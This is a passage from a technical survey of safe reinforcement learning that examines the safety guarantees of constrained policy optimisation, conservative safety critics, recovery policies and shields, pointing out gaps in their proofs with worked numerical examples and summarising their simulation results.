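The theorem also requires a bound on the variance of a policy that the agent has not yet run, and the proof of that bound appears to fail. The paper derives a bound for discounted costs that contains the term $(\gamma-\gamma^h)/(1-\gamma)^2$ for a horizon of $h$ steps, then lets $\gamma$ approach 1. For $h = 2$ the term equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit. The paper replaces it with a multiple of $h(1-h)$, which is negative for $h = 2$ and so lowers what is meant to be an upper bound.

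The implementation does not compute the bound. It treats two of the bound's terms as settings to tune and replaces maxima over states with averages, because the maxima made training unstable. In tests with seven simulated robots, ASCPO had lower costs than CPO and SCPO on most tasks, again with a cost limit of zero. These tests support the method as a heuristic, but they do not establish the probability stated in the theorem.

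### Limiting the chance of a high total

Another way to control bad episodes is to require that an episode's total cost exceed $\ell$ with probability at most $d$. CPO can do this by assigning a cost of 1 to each episode above $\ell$ and 0 to the rest, but when $d$ is 0.02, only about two episodes in a hundred have a nonzero cost to learn from. *TRC* (2023) constrains the average cost of the highest-cost fraction of episodes, which also depends on few data.

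Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost, which they can estimate from all episodes. Cantelli's inequality guarantees the limit for any distribution if

$$\ell - \mu \ge \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d} - 1}$$

For $d = 0.02$, the mean cost has to be 7 standard deviations below the cap. About 2 would be enough if costs followed a normal distribution, but the measured costs had much heavier tails. In two of the three test environments, the probability of exceeding the cap was about 30,000 and 2 million times as high as a normal distribution fitted to the final policies' costs would predict.

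Their method, Canary, inherits CPO's worst-case analysis. The mean cost may exceed $\ell$ by the same slack as in Proposition 2, and a longer expression bounds the violation of the Cantelli condition. Tangri and Calliess state that these bounds do not account for errors in the estimated advantages and costs, and that they grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless $\delta$ also shrinks. The experiments use undiscounted costs, $\gamma = 1$, which makes the denominator $(1-\gamma)^2$ zero and the bound infinite.

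When the update has no solution and no policy in the trust region has an estimated mean within $\ell$, Canary lowers the mean as far as it can. If some policy does have an estimated mean within $\ell$, Canary reduces the violation of the Cantelli condition while keeping the estimated mean within that limit. Neither these updates nor the normal one guarantees that the probability of exceeding the cap stays below $d$.

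With $d = 0.02$, Canary exceeded the cap in 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% of episodes in the three environments, averaged over 30 runs. CPO with the 0-or-1 cost exceeded it in 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%. Canary earned less reward, with 81 against CPO's 203 in the first environment. Its final policies in the first two environments did not satisfy the Cantelli condition, but they still exceeded the cap in less than 2% of episodes on average, because the condition is stricter than these cost distributions required. All these figures cover only the second half of training, so they leave out the early policies, which had the least experience to learn from.

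## Conservative safety critics: the per-update bound and its gaps

Bharadhwaj and colleagues try to offset the slack in CPO's bound by training a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure. The size of the overestimate is subtracted in the bound. The agent also uses the critic to reject risky actions while it explores. The method, called conservative safety critics (CSC), needs only a signal that reports each failure, not a model, a safe region or a safe starting policy. They conclude that the probability of failure stays bounded throughout training. At the settings they used, however, the best bound they can compute before an update is in the thousands, and it applies to the policy without the critic's filtering of actions.

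### The algorithm

Here $J_C$ is the probability of failure per episode. Training repeats three stages:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes, called an epoch. At each step it draws an action from the current policy and takes it only if the critic's estimate satisfies
$$Q_C(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\big(d - \hat J_C\big)$$
where $\hat J_C$ is the share of episodes in the previous epoch that ended in failure. Otherwise it draws again.
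2. The algorithm trains the critic on the stored experience.
3. It updates the policy to increase reward, with a Lagrange multiplier on the estimated cost and a cap $\delta$ on the average KL divergence.

The factor $1-\gamma$ spreads the remaining risk allowance over the steps of an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an episode has an effective length of 100 steps, so a limit of 0.03 allows at most 0.0003 per step.

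| Failure rate in the previous epoch | Threshold for $d = 0.03$ | Actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | Estimated risk of at most 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | Estimated risk of at most 0.01% |
| 0.03 | 0 | Estimated risk of exactly zero |
| 0.05 | −0.0002 | None, if the critic's output is never negative |

The threshold starts at zero because the algorithm sets the initial failure rate to $d$. In an epoch of 33 episodes or fewer, a single failure makes the next threshold negative.

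The threshold is also much stricter than its purpose requires. It is meant to limit the risk that one action adds, the cost advantage $A_C$, but the agent compares it with $Q_C$, the total probability of future failure. A policy that fails in 3% of episodes is within the limit, yet an accurate critic would give its typical first action a value of about 0.03 before any discounting, a hundred times the highest threshold.

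The agent therefore needs a rule for when no action passes the threshold. In the experiments, it draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk among those that pass, or among all 100 if none pass. Either way, it takes the action with the lowest estimate of the 100, so the threshold, as described, doesn't affect what the agent does.

### How the critic overestimates risk

The critic borrows from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning from a fixed set of data. CQL deliberately underestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign to overestimate risk. Their critic minimises

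$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q_C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

averaged over the states in the stored data $\mathcal{D}$. The target $y$ is the observed failure signal plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The term with weight $\alpha$ raises the estimates for actions that the current policy $\pi$ prefers and lowers them for actions that are common in the data.

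For a critic stored as a table, the exact minimum is easy to find. If $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(a|s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the stored actions in state $s$, then

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

The added term is never negative when averaged over the current policy's actions, so the critic overestimates the risk of the policy as a whole. It can still underestimate the risk of a single action. Suppose the data contain a safe and a risky action equally often, and the current policy takes the safe one 95% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula adds 0.45 to the estimate for the safe action and subtracts 0.45 from the estimate for the risky one. The average overestimate is about 0.4, as intended, but a filter that compares individual actions now favours the risky one. Keeping successive policies close together reduces this distortion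 for recent data, but not for older data in the buffer.

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared such a critic with the true answer on a double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration the agent controls. The critic overestimated risk. The comparison was qualitative and used one simple system, so it suggests that the critic is biased toward overestimating risk but doesn't show that the bias is as large as the theorem requires.

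### Lemma 1 and Theorem 1

Lemma 1 concerns CPO's surrogate cost $L_C$. It states that, with probability at least $1-\omega$, each update satisfies

$$L_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Theorem 1 adds CPO's worst-case error to get a bound on the new policy's true probability of failure:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

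- The sampling error $\zeta$ is the amount by which the measured failure rate falls short of the true one.
- The overestimate $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic exaggerates the cost advantage of the new policy's actions.
- The last term is the trust-region slack, where $\varepsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state.

The paper bounds $\zeta$ by $C'\sqrt{\log(1/\omega)}/N$ for $N$ samples, with an unspecified constant $C'$, but in a later proof the same error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, the usual rate for an average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, it takes about 23,000 episodes to ensure that the measured rate is at most 0.01 too low with $\omega = 0.01$. Under the paper's first bound with $C' = 1$, 215 episodes would be enough.

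Bharadhwaj and colleagues define $J_C$ as the undiscounted probability of failure, but the step from Lemma 1 to Theorem 1 uses a result about discounted costs, which can understate that probability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that fails only at step 300 of a 500-step episode could fail in 60% of episodes and still meet a limit of 0.03 on discounted cost.

### How large would the overestimate have to be?

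The theorem keeps the new policy within the limit only if the overestimate outweighs the two positive terms:

$$\Delta \ge (1-\gamma)\,\zeta + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{1-\gamma}$$

$\varepsilon_C$ depends on the new policy, so nobody can calculate it before the update. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore use a worst-case value of 2, which they derive from capping the critic's output at 1. With the values in their appendix, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\Delta$ must exceed 28 even without sampling error.

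A critic that estimates probabilities cannot reach the required overestimate. If its estimates and the true probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, every advantage lies between −1 and 1, so the estimated and true advantages differ by at most 2. The same argument shows that $\varepsilon_C$ is at most 1, but this only lowers the required overestimate to 14. For an overestimate of 2 to be enough under the paper's own condition, $\delta$ would have to fall to about $5\times10^{-5}$, which is 1/200 of the value used.

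Even 2 is too high, because the update must satisfy its constraint using the exaggerated estimate. The constraint limits the average estimated advantage to $(1-\gamma)(d-\hat J_C)$, which never exceeds 0.0003 for $d = 0.03$. An overestimate of 28 would then require a true average advantage of about −28, but no action can reduce the probability of failure by more than 1. If the old policy fails in 3% of episodes, its actions carry an average future risk of at most 0.03, so the new policy's actions can lower the risk by no more than that. $\Delta$ is then at most about 0.03, which lowers the bound by about 3, while the slack may be as large as 1,400.

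Even with the tighter slack of 99, which requires limiting the divergence in every state, $\Delta$ would have to be about 1. This is still about thirty times too large for a policy that is already fairly safe.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also derive how large the weight $\alpha$ must be to produce the required $\Delta$. Their formula contains constants, unknown to the agent, that describe how predictable the environment is. It also divides by the average of $\pi_k(a|s)/\pi_{k-1}(a|s) - 1$ over the current policy's actions, where $\pi_{k-1}$ is the preceding policy. This average is zero wherever the two policies coincide, so the required weight is infinite there. For small policy changes, the average is about twice the KL divergence, or 0.02 for $\delta = 0.01$.

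| Quantity | Needed under the paper's condition | Possible or used |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate $\Delta$, with $\delta = 0.01$ | 28 | At most 2 |
| Step size $\delta$, with $\Delta = 2$ | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Critic weight $\alpha$, with $\delta = 0.01$ | At least 1,400 | 0.5 |

A smaller trust region doesn't lower the required weight. At $\delta = 5\times10^{-5}$, the formula gives a weight of about 20,000, because the overestimate shrinks faster than the slack's $\sqrt{\delta}$ term. In the tabular formula, a weight of that size changes an action's estimate by 200 when the policy makes the action 1% more common.

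### Where the proof departs from the algorithm

The proof of Lemma 1 starts from the filter. Every action the agent took had $Q_C$ below the threshold, so its estimated advantage was below the threshold too. The proof then averages over the new policy's actions, which the agent has not yet drawn or checked. Suppose the old policy proposes action A, with an estimated risk of 0, and action B, with an estimated risk of 0.5, and the filter lets through only A. Every executed action satisfies the condition, but the new policy could still choose B with probability 0.4, which would make its average estimated risk 0.2.

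The lemma would also follow if each update solved the constrained problem exactly, because the problem limits the new policy's estimated cost. The algorithm instead takes gradient steps on the policy and the multiplier, and a Lagrangian method can leave the constraint unmet for many updates. The multiplier update printed in the appendix also has the wrong sign, since it lowers $\lambda$ when the estimated cost exceeds the limit. This may be a misprint, but the argument for a second theorem, which states that the constraint slows the growth of reward only mildly, also assumes that $\lambda$ decreases at every update.

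The theorem uses the failure rate of the policy $\pi_k$ alone, but the agent measures the failure rate of $\pi_k$ combined with the filter. If the policy alone would fail in 20% of episodes and the filter cuts this to 2%, then the error $\zeta$ is 0.18 no matter how many episodes the agent runs. The estimate of the policy's own failure rate gets less accurate as the filter prevents more failures.

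The filter also means that Theorem 1 doesn't cover the agent's actual behaviour, because the agent executes whichever of 100 sampled actions the critic rates least risky. This should be safer than following the policy alone if the critic is accurate, but it can be more dangerous early in training, when the critic is mostly wrong.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge part of this in an appendix on practical considerations. They limit the number of draws because a very large $\alpha$ would make the critic reject every action, so the agent would stop acting and training would never finish. They concede that the limit breaks the safety guarantee early in training, while the critic is inaccurate, but report that the guarantee holds empirically for most of the run.

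### One update or a whole run?

The probability $1-\omega$ applies to each update separately, but extending it to a run of 1,000 updates would take only about 3.3 times as many episodes. The sampling error depends on $\omega$ only through $\sqrt{\log(1/\omega)}$, which rises by a factor of 1.8 when $\omega$ falls from 0.05 to 0.00005, and the extra episodes offset this increase if the error shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate. It is harder to ensure that the overestimate is large enough at all 1,000 updates, because a smaller $\omega$ accounts only for sampling error.

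*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves a statement about the whole run directly. With probability at least $1-\omega$, the constraint holds in every episode from 1 to $N$. At step $t$ the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of what its safe backup policy would cost after the proposed action, and takes the action only if

$$\sum_{j<t}\gamma^{j} C_j + \gamma^{t}\, Q_C^{\text{backup}}(s_t,a_t) < d$$

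Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The proof depends on a single event, that the learned model's error bounds hold in all $N$ episodes, so there are no separate error probabilities to add up. The critic evaluates a fixed policy, so it does not become outdated as the agent learns. The theorem also covers the actions the agent executes. However, unlike CSC, the method requires a backup policy and a model with valid error bounds.

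### The theorem on total failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also bound the number of failures over a whole run. They state that if the limit shrinks as $d_t \propto 1/\sqrt{t}$, the total number of failures after $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|T}$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The failure rate would then fall towards zero.

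The proof adds up the bound of Theorem 1 over the episodes, with one episode per update. The terms for the limit and the sampling error give totals that grow as the square root of the number of episodes. The proof drops the two remaining terms, the trust-region slack and the overestimate, together. Dropping them is valid only if the overestimate always outweighs the slack, which brings back the requirement of 28. If the overestimate is too small by any fixed amount, the bound on total failures grows in proportion to the number of episodes instead of its square root.

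The theorem also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, but the experiments use robots with continuous states and actions, for which the bound is infinite. The bound guarantees little even on a small grid. With 100 states, 4 actions, 500-step episodes and all constants set to 1, it exceeds the number of episodes for the first 200,000 episodes. The experiments also keep the limit fixed, so they do not test the schedule the theorem requires.

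### Failures in the experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in five simulated environments, with four random seeds. In two, an agent (a point in one, a car in the other) must steer to a goal past traps, and it dies if it spends too long inside a trap. In two others, a robot arm must push a block, without toppling it in one and without moving it out of a marked area in the other. In the last, a four-legged robot must walk without falling, and every method starts from a controller that can already stand.

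They compared CSC with CPO and three other methods:

- a trust-region method that ignores failures;
- the same method with a reward penalty of 10 for each failure;
- a method that trains 20 critics and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

CSC had the fewest failures, up to 50% fewer than earlier safe exploration methods, and its reward was comparable or better. CPO and the method with 20 critics also eventually approached zero failures, but much later than CSC. The main comparison gives the limit as 0.03, but the appendix gives 0.05 for what appear to be the full results of the same comparison.

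Lower limits led to fewer failures and slower growth in reward. Even with the limit at zero, agents failed quite a few times at the start, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to errors in the untrained critic. Their theory does not account for these errors. With positive limits, the average failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. On tasks where stability itself is hard to achieve, the researchers expect the method to fail without further assumptions, and they suggest starting agents on easier tasks.

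In the car task, starting with 1,000 recorded steps in the replay buffer, each labelled safe or unsafe, reduced early failures for every method. CSC improved the most.

These results are good evidence that the full method reduces failures in simulation, but they don't show that the conservative term is responsible. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for that term and found nearly the same performance. If the overestimate kept the agent safe, a hundredfold change in its weight should matter. Choosing the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk could explain much of the benefit by itself.

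### Safety critics trained before the task

Two methods from the same year train their critics before the agent starts its target task. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces one of them, safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL). The agent first practises in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator or a slower version of the task. During practice, the critic already filters the policy's actions and learns from the filtered behaviour. If it learned from unfiltered behaviour, it would rate a cautious action as dangerous whenever a reckless one had followed it. In the target task, the agent samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If all of them are above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

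Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the safe set, but they state that their assumptions hold only for the analysis, not for the experiments. They assume that the critic is exact for every state and action it was trained on, and that the practice data cover everything the agent meets later. They also assume that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, and that every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state. As written, this last condition only requires some chance of reaching safety, so it allows a state where every action fails 90% of the time.

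A critic that is exact for the practice policy may also be wrong about the new one. The published algorithm doesn't update the critic in the second phase, so the critic still estimates the risk of taking the current action and then returning to the cautious practice policy. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the new policy takes a 5% risk at every step. Each action passes because the critic's estimate includes no later risks. Over 20 steps, the agent fails with probability 0.64. An exact critic of the new policy would have included the later risks and rejected the first action.

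In a navigation task with lava pits, SQRL fell into the lava in about 1% of attempts. A simulated four-legged robot using SQRL fell about 5% of the time when it learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after practising at 0.3, and an agent without a safety critic fell about three times as often. In a task where a robot hand turns a cube, SQRL dropped the cube least often but performed worse than the unconstrained agent. These figures leave out failures during practice, so they are a fair measure of safety only if the practice takes place in a simulator.

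*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the critic to decide which of two policies acts. A task policy pursues reward alone. When the critic rates its proposed action as too risky, a recovery policy trained to minimise risk takes over. Both the critic and the recovery policy start by training on recorded violations, which people can collect under supervision. The task policy is trained on each step as if its own proposal had been carried out, so it learns that dangerous proposals lead back to safety instead of to reward.

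The Recovery RL paper proves no theorem and leaves formal guarantees to future work. The mechanism keeps the agent away from danger if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk. The paper compares Recovery RL with five earlier methods, including SQRL, on six simulated tasks with ten seeds each. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's. On a real surgical-research robot, with three runs per method, it was about three times as high. A high ratio can come from more successes as well as fewer violations, but the supplementary results also show fewer violations at similar success rates.

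In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy failed to escape. No theorem about the critic alone covers this weakness. Thananjeyan and colleagues find the result encouraging, because the same signal could be used to call a human supervisor.

### Critics that underestimate cost

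There is good reason to make the cost critic conservative, even though the bound built on that conservatism fails. A reward critic can be wrong about every value and still rank the actions correctly, but a safety rule compares the cost critic's value with a fixed limit, so an underestimate can let an unsafe action through. In Theorem 1, an underestimate makes $\Delta$ negative, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ an average underestimate of 0.01 raises the bound on the failure probability by 1. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same argument about fixed limits for agents that learn from recorded data. It trains several cost critics and uses an upper confidence bound on their estimates.

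Ordinary cost critics tend to underestimate cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, attribute this to agents choosing the action with the lowest estimate. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Training then passes the error on to earlier states. Gao and colleagues tested CPO and PID Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method whose multiplier also responds to the current excess and its rate of change, and found that the critics' estimates were consistently lower than the average cost of 1,000 episodes.

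The filter in CSC is subject to the same effect. If the agent draws 100 actions that each carry a 10% risk, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the lowest estimate will on average be about 12 points too low, so the agent will usually find an action that looks entirely safe.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), stores unsafe states from recent episodes and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The extra cost depends on the distance to the ten nearest stored states, and the algorithm adjusts the weight of this cost according to whether the critic's recent estimates were too low or too high. Like the fear model of Lipton and colleagues, MICE keeps a record of past dangerous states.

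Their theorem has the same form as that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $I$ is the expected extra cost of the new policy, but the proof obtains it by averaging over the states that the old policy visits. If the new policy goes closer to the remembered dangers, $I$ is larger than the proof supports and the stated bound is too low. The slack is again 1,400 times $\varepsilon_C$, compared with a cost limit of 25.

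A second theorem, for critics stored as tables, states that the estimates converge to the true optimal costs. This requires the extra cost to shrink to zero, so the algorithm multiplies the weight on that cost by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$th update. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is 0.37 at the hundredth update and below 0.01 at the five-hundredth. As the extra cost disappears, $I$ goes to zero and the bound becomes the same as CPO's.

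The measured results are better than the theory. Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight main simulated tasks with six seeds each. It had far fewer violations than the other methods and similar or better reward, and its cost estimates ended close to the true values. In the four tasks where a robot must run below a speed limit, they report zero violations throughout training, meaning that the average cost stayed below 25. The robot could still have exceeded the speed limit at times.

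They also replaced the learned extra cost with fixed amounts of 3, 5 and 15. Reward fell, and adding 5 produced more violations than adding 3. Adding the same amount everywhere gives the agent no information about which actions to avoid, although Theorem 1 of Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggests that a larger overestimate always means more safety. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argue that too much caution can flatten the critic's estimates until they give the policy little guidance. Their critic adjusts its conservatism according to its uncertainty.

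## Shields computed from a known model

A shield can reject dangerous actions from the first step of training, because an engineer computes it beforehand from a model of the environment. A safety critic, by contrast, has to learn which actions to reject from failures that have already happened. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the model is right, an agent with such a shield never breaks its safety rule, however badly it learns. This guarantee rules out individual failures instead of limiting an expected cost, and it has no probability of error.

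### From a safety rule to a set of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve. It has to learn to keep the heater's energy use low, because nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level. But the engineer does know that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and that between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

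The engineer builds the shield in four steps:

1. Write the safety rule as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads each observation and action and enters an error state when the agent breaks the rule. For the tank, the automaton has to track how long the valve has had its current setting. The method covers only rules whose violations show up after a finite number of steps. "The tank never overflows" is such a rule, but "the tank eventually fills up" is not.
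2. Write the abstraction as a second automaton. It must accept every sequence of observations and actions that the real environment can produce, and it may accept others as well. It needs no probabilities and no rewards.
3. Combine the two automata into a game between the agent and an opponent that stands for the environment. Each state of the game consists of one state from each automaton. At every turn the opponent picks the next observation and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the first automaton enters its error state.
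4. Solve the game backwards from the losing states. Mark every state from which the opponent can force a loss whatever the agent does, then every state from which it can force a marked state, and continue until no more states qualify. The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe for ever.

During training, the shield tracks the current state of the game and allows only actions that keep the game in the winning region.

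The abstraction can be much simpler than the environment. In a test with a simulated car, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. In each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn at most 7.5 degrees, so its tightest turn had a radius of about 23 pixels. A warning at 60 pixels therefore left enough room to turn away.

### Why the valve must stay shut above 93 litres

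The game for the tank has 602 states. One represents any violation of the rules, and another represents all behaviour that the abstraction excludes. The remaining 600 is consistent with 100 water levels combined with six valve histories (the valve has been open or closed for one, two or at least three seconds).

The solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit comes from counting back in whole litres from the highest permitted level, assuming the worst case, in which 2 litres flow in every second and nothing flows out.

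| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Highest safe level | Worst level at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 97 | 97 + 2 = 99 |
| 2 | 95 | 95 + 4 = 99 |
| 3 (about to open) | 93 | 93 + 6 = 99 |

The level must stay below 100 litres, and from 94 it could reach 100. From 93 it can reach 99 at most, and the agent can then close the valve, after which the level cannot rise. Similarly, a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out, so the agent may close it only at 4 litres or more.

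Opening the valve at 94 litres would often be harmless, since some water usually flows out in the meantime. The shield still forbids it, because the abstraction includes the worst case but not its probability.

### Listing safe actions or overwriting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Both give the same safety guarantee, but they differ in which learning algorithms they work with. A pre-shield needs an algorithm that can choose from a restricted list. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that can do this. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that can't be retrained.

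When a shield overwrites an action, the learning algorithm can either penalise the agent's original choice or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Crediting it gives the agent no incentive to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield replaces them with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even with penalties the final policy may choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

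A post-shield can also take a ranked list of actions from the agent and execute the highest-ranked safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path.

### The correctness proof

The proof is by induction. Training starts in the winning region. From any state in that region, whatever the next observation is, at least one action leads to a state in the region, because otherwise the backward calculation would have marked the current state. The shield allows only such actions, so the agent always has an allowed action and stays in the region. No state in the region breaks the rule, so the agent never breaks it as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows.

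The proof does not depend on the learner, so it holds for an untrained network at its first step and for a policy just after a bad update. It involves no sampling error, trust-region slack or error probability that accumulates over updates. CPO's theorem bounds the expected cost of the next policy, whereas the shield's guarantee covers every action the agent executes.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. For every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far in which taking the action creates a positive probability of breaking the rule, whatever the agent does afterwards, so a less restrictive shield would need a more precise abstraction.

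In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded agents followed their rules and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The game score did not change. A shield protects only against what its rules describe. Neither rule in Seaquest covers enemies, so an agent with this shield can still lose lives in combat, which Alshiekh and colleagues would not count as a violation.

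### Where the model enters

The agent also wins the game immediately if the environment does something that the abstraction excludes. Without this condition, the environment could make the water jump from 50 litres to 100, and no state would be safe. But the condition also weakens the theorem, which now guarantees only that the agent won't break the rule before the environment leaves the abstraction.

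Suppose someone fits a stronger pump that delivers 3 litres a second. The shield still allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, so the level can reach 102 and the tank can overflow without contradicting the theorem. What follows may be worse, because the game as constructed treats the state for excluded behaviour as winning whatever the agent does, so the shield allows every action from then on. A practical system should treat excluded behaviour as an alarm. For states outside the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues (2025) recommend a fallback such as braking or landing.

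A shield with correct flow rates can still fail if it receives wrong observations. If the level sensor reads 2 litres too low, the shield receives 93 when the tank holds 95, and opening the valve can raise the level to 101. The problem is greater when the observations come from a camera. A shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. In the Seaquest test, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator, values that a real submarine would have to measure.

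The induction also requires a safe starting state. If training begins at 97 litres with the valve just opened, the level may reach 103 and no action can prevent it. Some environments have no winning region, because the opponent can force a failure from every state. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore verifies before use that its shield can offer a safe action in every state.

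Finally, the game has to be small enough to solve. Solving time grows only in proportion to the size of the game, but that size is the product of the sizes of its parts. Five connected tanks, each with 600 states, would give about 8 × 10¹³ combinations. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more. Leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination, can make the game much smaller, but the engineer has to be sure that safety doesn't depend on them.

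### Shields that accept some risk

A worst-case game is of little use when anything can fail. If a drone's sensors might fail at any moment and the opponent decides when, the drone has no safe action. Probabilistic shields replace the opponent with a model that gives the probability of each outcome. For each action they calculate the risk of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; m_{h-1}(s')$$

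Here $m_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ within $h-1$ steps. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold $p$. If no action qualifies, the shield usually allows the least risky one. The horizon $h$ is often finite because, over unlimited time, even a very unlikely failure may be certain to happen.

The threshold does not limit the agent's total risk. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, but the shield does not enforce this. Könighofer and colleagues give a four-step example in which action A is always safe, action B fails with probability 0.1, and the aim is to keep the total probability of failure to 0.1. The shield allows B at every step, because the risk from that step on is only 0.1 if the agent chooses A afterwards. An agent that always chooses B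 fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34. The safety critic in SQRL has a similar flaw, but the shield's risk estimates are exact.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative rule instead of a fixed threshold. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a chosen multiple of the lowest risk available in that state. Some action is always allowed, even in a state where every option is dangerous. They acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. Calculating risk from the worst later choices instead of the best would prevent this but could leave the agent with no allowed action.

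The shield was tested on the arcade game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost counts as failure. The table gives the share of games won during 300 training episodes.

| Maze size and number of ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% |

Pac-Man loses a game only by being caught, and the shielded agent lost about 16% of games even in the smallest maze. In larger mazes, several ghosts can surround Pac-Man, and a shield that looks only ten steps ahead detects this too late. The shield also allowed riskier moves whenever the agent stopped making progress. Its model of the ghosts came from observing them in smaller mazes, so the risks it calculated were estimates.

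### Calculating the risk during the run

Jansen and colleagues left the dots out of their Pac-Man models, which reduced one maze from roughly 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², but building the shield for the largest maze still took about six hours. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this work by calculating risks only for situations that the agent is about to reach. It uses a two-player version of Snake in which a snake chooses a direction only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each direction at the next crossing.

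Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in every measurement. At 20 steps the average was below a second, but the slowest calculation took about three, and the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Since the calculation has no guaranteed maximum time, the method suits only agents that can safely wait for the result, which may include a robot in a corridor but not an aircraft that has to keep moving.

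The same experiments also tested the effect of removing the shield after training. Four trained versions of an agent that tries to cut off its opponent each played 1,000 games with and without a shield. An "informed" shield blocked actions and also penalised the agent for each one.

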